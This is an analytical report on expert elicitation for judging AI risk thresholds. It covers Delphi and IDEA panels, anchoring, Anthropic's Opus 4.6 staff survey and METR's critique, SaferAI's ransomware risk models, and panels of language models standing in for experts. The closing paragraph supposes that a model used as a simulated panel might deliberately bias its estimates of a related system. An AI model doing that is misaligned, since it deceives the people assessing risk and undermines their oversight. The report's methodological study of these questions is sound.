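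In the best test of IDEA's discussion step, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) asked 76 people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They could later check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions. After discussion in eight groups, 58 people answered again, and 36 of the 44 who changed a best guess became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

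The gains for whole groups were small. Six groups became more accurate and two became less accurate, and when a group's average moved, it moved towards the truth only about half the time. The study also had no control group, so the chance to reconsider may have helped as much as the discussion did.

Much of the benefit of discussion probably came from catching mistakes. In one group, all the experts but one estimated the starfish density at 0.5 or less, and the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was about 10. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The median was already 0.5 or less before the discussion, so using it instead of the mean would have achieved part of the same improvement.

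More data support performance weights. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 580 test questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, so the improvement came from their narrower intervals.

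They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If luck explained all the differences, a real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts are better calibrated than others.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. Using separate questions to set the weights and test the method fixes the second problem but not the first. Another comparison by Cooke and colleagues better addresses the first, because it measured only how far each forecast's central value was from the truth. Averaging the experts' central values gave errors 1.46 times as large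 as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore cut the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting. Most of the improvement came from asking for full distributions and combining them, which needs no test questions.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried Cooke's weights on the reef data and similarly concluded that the weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

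For AI thresholds, the larger difficulty is finding questions to test the experts with. A good test question draws on the same knowledge as the real question, has a similar format, and has an answer the experts can't look up. The questions can't come from a record of models becoming able to replace a research team, because no such record exists. But a developer could ask outside experts to predict its unpublished results, such as the completion rate for each step of a laboratory trial, or the time engineers took on a set of tasks with and without AI. This would test whether the experts understand how models affect people's performance, but not whether they can recognize that a model has crossed a threshold.

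The answers to such questions would also tend to share a cause. If ten of the questions concern a single new model's scores, and that model is a leap like Claude Mythos Preview, every expert will guess too low on all ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that Cooke's score then counts one surprise as many separate failures. In simulations with related questions, the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

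The simplest correction shrinks the mismatch statistic *T* in proportion to the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the example above carry only as much information as six independent ones, Expert B's *T* falls from 15 to 9, the calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.03, and B's weight goes from 0.5% to about 7%. B still looks overconfident, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

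Brief training in probabilistic reasoning seems to improve forecasts a little. Welton Chang and colleagues studied thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Some volunteers received training that took less than an hour, and it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The tournament questions were about world politics and mostly resolved within months, so forecasters got regular feedback, but an expert who judges whether a model could help build a weapon may never learn the answer.

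### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest recent use of Delphi on AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, participants saw the anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers.

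The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and people rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms across the world. They did this once assuming no new precautions against AI risks and once with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. They also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it.

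The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new precautions | 95% interval | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
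| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | at least 5% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic precautions, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a headline that 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The paper is more careful, describing the numbers in its footnotes as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level for comparison. But it weakens this caution by arguing that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, since that argument only works if 10% means something close to one time in ten.

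There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The definition of catastrophe treats a $100 billion loss the same as a million deaths, and such a loss over five years is far easier to imagine. The participants were risk specialists rating the areas they work on, and many had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but for events that kill around 800 million people, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

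The combining rule matters here too, because the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. The study averaged their probabilities. A geometric mean of odds would probably have left fewer than 18 risks above the 10% line. The intervals in the table show roughly how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts. They don't account for the choice of combining rule or for any error the experts share.

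A reader also cannot combine the risks into a total. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap (an AI-designed pathogen fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), the risks are likely to be correlated, and nobody asked the experts for a total.

The study is decent evidence that many specialists take the possibility of catastrophe within five years seriously and expect ordinary precautions to reduce the risk without removing it. It is weak evidence about the order of the top risks, because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. A developer can't use it to judge whether a system has crossed a threshold, because none of the questions were about a specific model or level of ability.

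### Running a panel for a threshold judgment

A panel doesn't need to be large. In the reef study, combining the estimates of all 58 participants gave no better answers than the typical group of five to nine. The guide by Hemming and colleagues recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people. Starting with at least a dozen is sensible, because about a quarter of the reef participants dropped out between rounds.

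By that standard, Anthropic surveyed enough people, but they all worked for the same company. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 16 estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding more colleagues hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of six independent estimates. A developer would therefore gain more from replacing half the panel with outsiders than from doubling it. For an AI research threshold, the outsiders could include researchers at other laboratories, evaluators, practiced forecasters, and people who manage research teams in other fields.

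Seniority is a poor guide for choosing experts. In the reef study, years of experience, qualifications and self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy. The best guide is past accuracy on similar questions, if there are records of it. If there aren't, the organizer can invite anyone who understands the questions well enough to answer them, and seek out people who are likely to disagree. The person who needs the verdict shouldn't run the discussion.

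At least two specialists from outside the panel should check the questions for ambiguity. Panel members can look up anything in the first round, but the organizer should wait until the discussion to share its own summary of the evidence, because people tend to anchor on the first number they see. The evidence should then include the raw results along with the headline scores: which tasks the model failed, how testers handled cheating, what tools the model had, and which tests have saturated. Outsiders may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see this evidence, but without it they would mostly be guessing from public benchmarks.

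Once the questions are ready, the process takes two to six weeks. A better model may come out in that time, so each question should name a specific version. A two-day workshop would be faster if the experts can attend.

Finally, the organizer should record the expert's code name, the date, the estimates from both rounds, the evidence that mattered most to the expert, and what result would change their mind. If an expert doesn't give an estimate, the organizer should leave that entry blank. Keeping both rounds lets a reviewer see whether experts changed their estimates because of an argument or just drifted towards the middle. Recording the reasons also makes the estimates easier to update. If four experts gave low probabilities because the model kept failing at one kind of task, and its successor passes, the developer knows to ask those four for new estimates.

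## How anchors and question wording distort expert answers

A number that panel members have just seen tends to pull their estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants watched the spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. This 20-point difference was 36% of the difference between the two arbitrary numbers. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

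The anchoring effect has held up well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, and found stronger effects than the original researchers had. But their anchors were true statements. For example, they told some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Someone who doesn't know the distance can reasonably take such a limit as a hint. Experiments with plainly irrelevant numbers have given weaker and less consistent results.

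Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave real-estate agents different asking prices for the same house, then had them inspect and value it. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices, yet few agents listed the asking price among their main considerations.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also helps explain overconfidence, because people who give a range start from a best guess and adjust too little. To test this, they asked one group to name limits for 24 quantities, each set so that the true value had only a 10% chance of falling beyond it. The true values fell beyond these limits 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical limits and gave the odds that the true value fell within each one. Odds consistent with the first group's answers would have been 9 to 1,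 but the typical answer was 3 to 1. People therefore sounded much surer when they named a value than when they named a probability.

### Every task or every occupation

The second result shows *framing*, in which people answer differently depending on how a question is worded. The research group AI Impacts has found this effect among AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. It asked both groups to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it.

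*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and largest of these surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
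|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap still matters. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, because the questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

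The form of the answer mattered too. For the task question, the combined answer was 17 years away when people gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate. They also cite a study in which showing college graduates the odds of some rare events lowered their estimates of the existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

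Asking about a slightly different quantity can mislead in a similar way. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported a much larger gain in speed than in value, so a developer that asked only about speed could overestimate the gain in output.

Thresholds for AI research involve the same distinction between tasks and occupations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 may be approaching the performance of entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria, but is still far from automating all of Anthropic's AI research. A survey could therefore make the model seem close to the threshold or far from it, depending on whether it asked about those tasks or about all of the research.

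### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had a decent reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gave the result as 0 of 16.

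METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the questionnaire in more detail. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each saw a 0.1% chance. The first set of answers was just as vague. If "already possible" counts as 100%, the average probability could have been anywhere from 22% to 66%. METR rated this as a significant problem. This seems right, because a developer can't call a risk very low based on answers that allow for nearly even odds.

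The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards. The opening line, which described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", was fairly neutral because it mentioned both outcomes. The most important question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This label was worse because it showed respondents what the company expected and directed their attention to what the model lacked.

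METR thought it plausible that these cues made low answers somewhat more likely, but rated them as a minor problem. An employee who knows that a high answer means more work for colleagues has a reason to give a low one, although someone worried about safety might tend to give a high one. Anthropic didn't give anyone a version without the cues, so their effect is unknown.

The follow-up could bias the result in two ways. Suppose a company surveys 100 people, 30 of whom believe that the model has crossed the threshold, and 10% of each group misread the question. Then 27 of the believers and 7 of the others answer "yes", for a total of 34. If the company contacts only those 34 and corrects the misreadings, the count falls to 27, because the company never contacts the three believers who answered "no" by mistake. The result is now three below the true count of 30, a small error and less than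 the original error of four. Pressure is a bigger danger, because if a third of the 27 back down when a colleague questions them, the count falls to 18.

METR rated the follow-up a minor problem too, and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. That rating seems too lenient, because the follow-up changed the result from 5 of 16 to 0 of 16, a larger change than any other known feature of the survey produced.

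One of the five also never directly gave a new answer. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer, and it expected Anthropic to make the correction. "None" is a much stronger claim than "none of those who answered", even though one answer out of 16 would hardly have changed the verdict.

Anthropic's next survey shows how much the follow-up matters for comparisons. For Claude Mythos Preview, 1 of 18 people thought the company already had a drop-in replacement, and 4 saw a 50% chance of one after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, but didn't hold one. The published results rose from 0 of 16 with follow-up to 5 of 18 without it. The initial answers are more comparable because both sets were given before any follow-up, and they barely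 changed, from 31% to 28%, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. Both surveys included too few people for either comparison to be reliable.

The same system card describes another one-sided check. Anthropic investigated staff claims that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own, and found that each was smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. It checked only these positive claims, not whether staff had underrated other contributions, and acknowledged that this introduced some selection bias.

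### Why METR accepted the verdict anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, based on evidence from outside the survey. This evidence included METR's own time-horizon tests, early results from a programming test called MirrorCode, and the lack of public reports of automated research. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. These sources have their own weaknesses, but a leading survey title can't affect how a model performs on METR's tasks. However, much of the evidence arrived after the model's release, so it could only confirm Anthropic's decision after the fact.

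METR was less sure about Anthropic's next step, which was to infer that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR marked this inference "uncertain" because AI could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction. Even accurate answers to a survey about replacing researchers would not have revealed that possibility.

### Redesigning the survey

METR recommended neutral wording, finer answer options, a larger sample, and a better description of respondents' access to the model. The table applies these recommendations and adds a few others.

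| Feature | February survey | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Named the level of safeguards at stake | "Working with Claude Opus 4.6" |
| Opening | Called the survey a main input for the ruling | "We will use your answers to assess the model. High and low estimates are equally useful." |
| Table label | Capabilities "we don't expect to see" | "What the model can and cannot do" |
| Main question | Drop-in replacement with "modest" improvements | The same job, with a written list of its duties and of the improvements allowed |
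| Answer | Lowest choice "below 50%" | Any percentage, or at least a choice of "below 1%" |
| Sample | 16 employees | About 60 people from every research area, including outsiders |
| Access | Some had used earlier versions of the model | Each person's model version, hours of use and tools |
| Follow-up | Only people with high answers | Equal numbers of people with high and low answers |
| Missing answer | Counted as "no" | Reported as missing |

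Asking experts to write in their own percentage is better than giving them a list of choices, because a list suggests which answers are normal. It won't make people good at judging small probabilities, so the organizer shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.1% and 1%, but it can distinguish both from 45%. The form shouldn't include example odds, given how far they moved the college graduates' answers.

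The larger sample mainly helps find pockets of automation. If the model could already replace junior staff in areas that employ 10% of researchers, a random sample of 16 would miss all of those areas 19% of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss them 0.2% of the time. More respondents can't correct a mistake that the whole company shares, which is one reason to include outsiders. Anthropic improved on its earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users, by deliberately including people in general research and maintenance. But light users may not know what the model can do with good tools, so the analyst should report their answers separately.

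Someone outside the team that wants the verdict should conduct the follow-up, using the same neutral script for everyone. The published result should show the answers from before and after the follow-up. The company should also decide in advance which results would count for or against the model having crossed the threshold. Anthropic had set no such rule for Opus 4.6, beyond expecting a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas.

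With 60 people, the organizer could also randomly ask half of them about tasks and half about the job. A group that size is too small to measure a small wording effect, but large enough to notice one as big as AI Impacts found.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders. An outside interviewer would make it easier for a junior employee to disagree with the company's view. The paper also reasonably calls for precise definitions, and for Anthropic to say so if its surveys mostly capture a general impression.

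### When to start from an earlier number

Experts judging a new model usually know the verdict on the last one, the published trend and what some colleagues think. They can reasonably use this information, but they err when they give any of it more weight than its accuracy justifies. A trend line is quite informative, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune, which misled people because it carried no information.

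If a forecast *F* and a new measurement *M* have independent errors of typical size *f* and *m*, the best simple combination is

estimate = (*F*/*f*² + *M*/*m*²) / (1/*f*² + 1/*m*²)

Suppose the trend predicts a time horizon of 20 hours, with a typical error of half a doubling. A new test gives 80 hours, two doublings higher, with a typical error of one doubling. The forecast then gets four times as much weight as the test, so the combined estimate rises by 0.4 doublings, to 26 hours. If the test were as accurate as the forecast, the estimate would rise by a full doubling, to 40 hours, and a reviewer who still answered 26 would be anchoring on the trend. A reviewer who has reason to suspect a trend break, such as a new training method, should assume a larger error for the forecast.

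The verdict on the previous model is a good starting point for judging a minor update, but it becomes misleading if reviewers only compare each model with the one before. Anthropic reported that nobody in its Opus 4.6 survey rated the improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the previous jump. This is reassuring only if the previous model was far below the threshold. If the threshold is 10 points away and every new model gains 3, the fourth one crosses it without any unusual jump. In its biology tests, Anthropic warned that comparing successive models can have a "frog-boiling effect" that hides a crossing. The remedy is to describe each new model's full distance from the threshold.

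A colleague's number deserves weight if the colleague has seen something new and can explain it. Otherwise it may just be the first number someone heard. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold boost to output from Mythos Preview, and that the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Staff who have read that number may repeat it in the next survey. A second median of four would then look like confirmation, even though it partly repeats the first.

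Trend lines can cause the same kind of double counting. Suppose each expert's estimate is half the published trend and half their own observations. A developer that averages the panel's result with the trend gives the trend 75% of the weight, probably without noticing. To avoid this, the organizer can show experts the raw test results first and collect their estimates, then show them the trend and the last verdict and collect a second set. It also helps to ask them in the second round why the trend might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues found in 2000 that a suggested price influenced car experts much less after they were asked for arguments against it.

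## Risk models that join test scores to expert estimates

A *risk model* spells out how a test score is supposed to relate to harm, which an average of a trend and a panel's opinion doesn't show. Experts estimate what a given test score would mean for each part of a harmful scenario, and a simulation combines their answers into an estimate of harm, such as dollars lost per year. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a method for this and applied it to cyberattacks.

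### The six steps

Murray and colleagues set out the method as follows:

1. Define a scenario by choosing an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a few that are realistic, have happened often, and seem likely to change with AI.
2. Break the scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when one does. The chance of success is split further, into the steps of an attack.
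3. Estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and industry data, and have a specialist review the result.
4. Choose an indicator for each factor. This could be any measurement of the AI system, but in practice it is a test that models are far from saturating and whose tasks have a clear order of difficulty.
5. Have experts map test results to factor values. They see one task and estimate the factor on the assumption that this is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They repeat this for about five tasks, using the IDEA protocol.
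6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the annual loss, and repeats this many times.

If an attack needs every step to succeed, the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If the attacker can try two independent routes, with chances *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For example, if the routes have chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 44%.

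In the second step, narrow factors are easier to estimate and to match to a test. But experts who estimate them separately may each imagine a different attack, in which case the combined estimate doesn't correspond to any of the attacks they imagined.

SaferAI also tested whether the review in the third step catches errors. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but a test with one reviewer can't show much about subtle ones.

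### A ransomware scenario in numbers

Suppose criminals lock small companies' files and demand payment. Leaving out the cost of recovery,

annual loss = attackers × attempts × chance of success × share of victims who pay × ransom

The table assumes that 30% of victims pay. That share and the top row's figures for attackers, attempts and ransom come from SaferAI's worksheet for this kind of scenario, which *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reproduces. The bottom row's figures for attackers, attempts and ransom are the median estimates of SaferAI's human experts. The middle row and all the chances of success are invented.

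| Hardest task the AI can solve | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Ransom | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 200 | 5% | $550,000 | $16.5 million |
| Medium | 15 | 260 | 8% | $600,000 | $56 million |
| Hardest | 30 | 400 | 12% | $750,000 | $324 million |

No factor more than triples between the top and bottom rows, but the loss rises almost 20-fold because the increases multiply.

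The interval widens too. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each estimate is right to within some factor *f* in either direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total is right to within a factor of

*F* = exp(√Σ(ln *fᵢ*)²)

In the next table, uncertainty grows fastest for the numbers of attackers and attempts, as it did among SaferAI's experts. The payment share is treated as exact.

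| Hardest task | *f* for attackers, attempts, chance, ransom | *F* | 90% interval for annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 | $7 million to $37 million |
| Medium | 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.1 | $18 million to $175 million |
| Hardest | 3, 3, 1.5, 2 | 5.7 | $56 million to $1.9 billion |

A developer that wanted to keep the loss below $100 million would have to act at the medium level if it used the upper limit, but could wait for a more capable model if it used the central estimate.

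The bottom interval depends heavily on the independence assumption. If someone who overestimates one factor overestimates them all, the uncertainties multiply in full, and the interval runs from $12 million to $8.7 billion.

The choice of average also affects the result. The losses above are medians, but risk models usually give the expected loss, which is higher because it includes the effect of very large outcomes. With independent errors, the expected loss is about $19 million in the top row and $570 million in the bottom one. By these estimates, AI raises the median loss 20-fold and the expected loss 31-fold.

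### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single factor, the likelihood that a criminal group would create working malware with an AI system's help. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. As the indicator, they used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

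Eleven of the 20 experts invited to a two-hour online workshop accepted, and seven answered every question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. They all started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The researchers left out two experts' answers after confirming that both experts had misread the question.

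The direction of the result is plausible, but the experts disagreed too much for the numbers to be reliable. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, which is more than the 5 to 10 points the experts attributed to current models. The shared starting figure may also have pulled the experts' answers closer together, in which case their independent views differed even more.

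### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the work to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It also added a second test, BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to find them.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The scenario had ten factors with five levels of test difficulty each, so every expert would have had to make 50 estimates, all with a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. For the other eight scenarios, they got the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5,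 prompted to play five security experts.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single factor was the main cause across scenarios, so a developer that tracked only the chance of success would have missed much of the effect.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But some of the apparent fall in risk is a statistical artifact. Murray and colleagues found that the estimates without AI had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI. In the bottom row of the example above, removing the uncertainty would cut the expected loss from $570 million to $324 million,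 even with every best guess unchanged.

The nine human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and these disagreements grew as the test tasks got harder. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The experts also varied in how well they allowed for being wrong. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. The researchers measured this by correlating each expert's distance from the group average with the width of their range. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five difficulty levels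 of one factor.

On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Since the other eight scenarios use only simulated experts, their totals may be much too low.

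The researchers list many other limits. The models assume defenders don't adapt, although real ones would. They use two hacking tests as proxies for skills such as deceiving people, which neither test measures. The estimates cover rare, enormous losses poorly. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

The risk models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards. This is the right starting point for a threshold judgment, because the developer is deciding whether the system needs safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer could then estimate how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, which it can't do from a capability threshold alone.

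### Language models as the panel

At a rate of nine volunteers out of 43 for one scenario, expert panels could not assess every new model. Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA research center in Germany, tested whether language models can replace the whole panel. In their version of Delphi, one language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, and another instance acts as mediator between rounds.

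Nobody knows the true number of future attackers, so the researchers first tested the panel on numbers they could check. They hid one AI agent's result on a cybersecurity test (Cybench, BountyBench or CyberGym) and had the panel predict it in a single round from the other agents' results and descriptions. Predictions from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results.

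The BountyBench correlation is high partly because agents are far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, a difference that is easy to predict. A forecaster who knew only the average for each type of task would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the panels' correlation was about 0.71, which is good but lower than the overall figure of 0.95 or more.

The panels depended on relevant evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation within task types fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked them to recall Cybench scores without seeing the other agents' results.

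The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Using different personas also added little variety. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. Estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after mediation. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and the narrow spread after mediation doesn't indicate confidence.

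Lorenz and Fritz then repeated both SaferAI studies. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one human group on average, closer than the two human groups were to each other. Opus 4.1's panel gave higher estimates, 12.8 points away from the same group. In the ransomware study, both panels followed the human medians well for probabilities but not for quantities. With an AI that solves the hardest tasks, the estimates were:

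| Panel | Attackers | Attempts each | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

If these totals replace the 12,000 attempts in the earlier example, the annual loss is $226 million with GPT-5.1's figures and $4.3 billion with Opus 4.1's. Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 increases the loss about 19-fold, which is almost as large as the effect of AI in that example.

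One other disagreement came from ambiguous wording. The worksheet listed the average ransom as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the humans started from $550,000. A risk model that applied the 30% to the lower figure would have counted it twice and cut the estimated loss by 70%. The researchers found the cause in the language models' reasoning and reworded the question. They then reran the simulated panels, which would have taken weeks with human experts, and GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

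Lorenz and Fritz treat passing the checks on known results as necessary for a panel to be reliable, but a panel that passes may still be wrong about things nobody can check. An agent's hidden test score usually lies between the scores of similar agents, so the panel can interpolate. It has no comparable values to interpolate between when it estimates how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI made it easier. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the usual situation when a developer judges a new frontier model.

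Agreement with human experts is also weak support, because people and language models learn from the same reports and can share the same mistakes. In a third comparison, on sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the panels' median for 2050 under high warming was about half the human experts' median, and nobody will know for decades which is closer to the actual rise.

### Objections and the case for explicit models

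*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists. Several co-authors, including Murray, also worked on SaferAI's models, so the criticism comes largely from within the field.

These risk models need experts who understand both AI and the area at risk, and such people are scarce. SaferAI had trouble recruiting them even for cybersecurity, and biology may be harder. Panels of language models avoid the shortage, but they make the assessment circular because the models giving the estimates are closely related to the system being assessed. A capable enough model might even bias its answers on purpose. Using a different developer's model would reduce that danger but not remove it.

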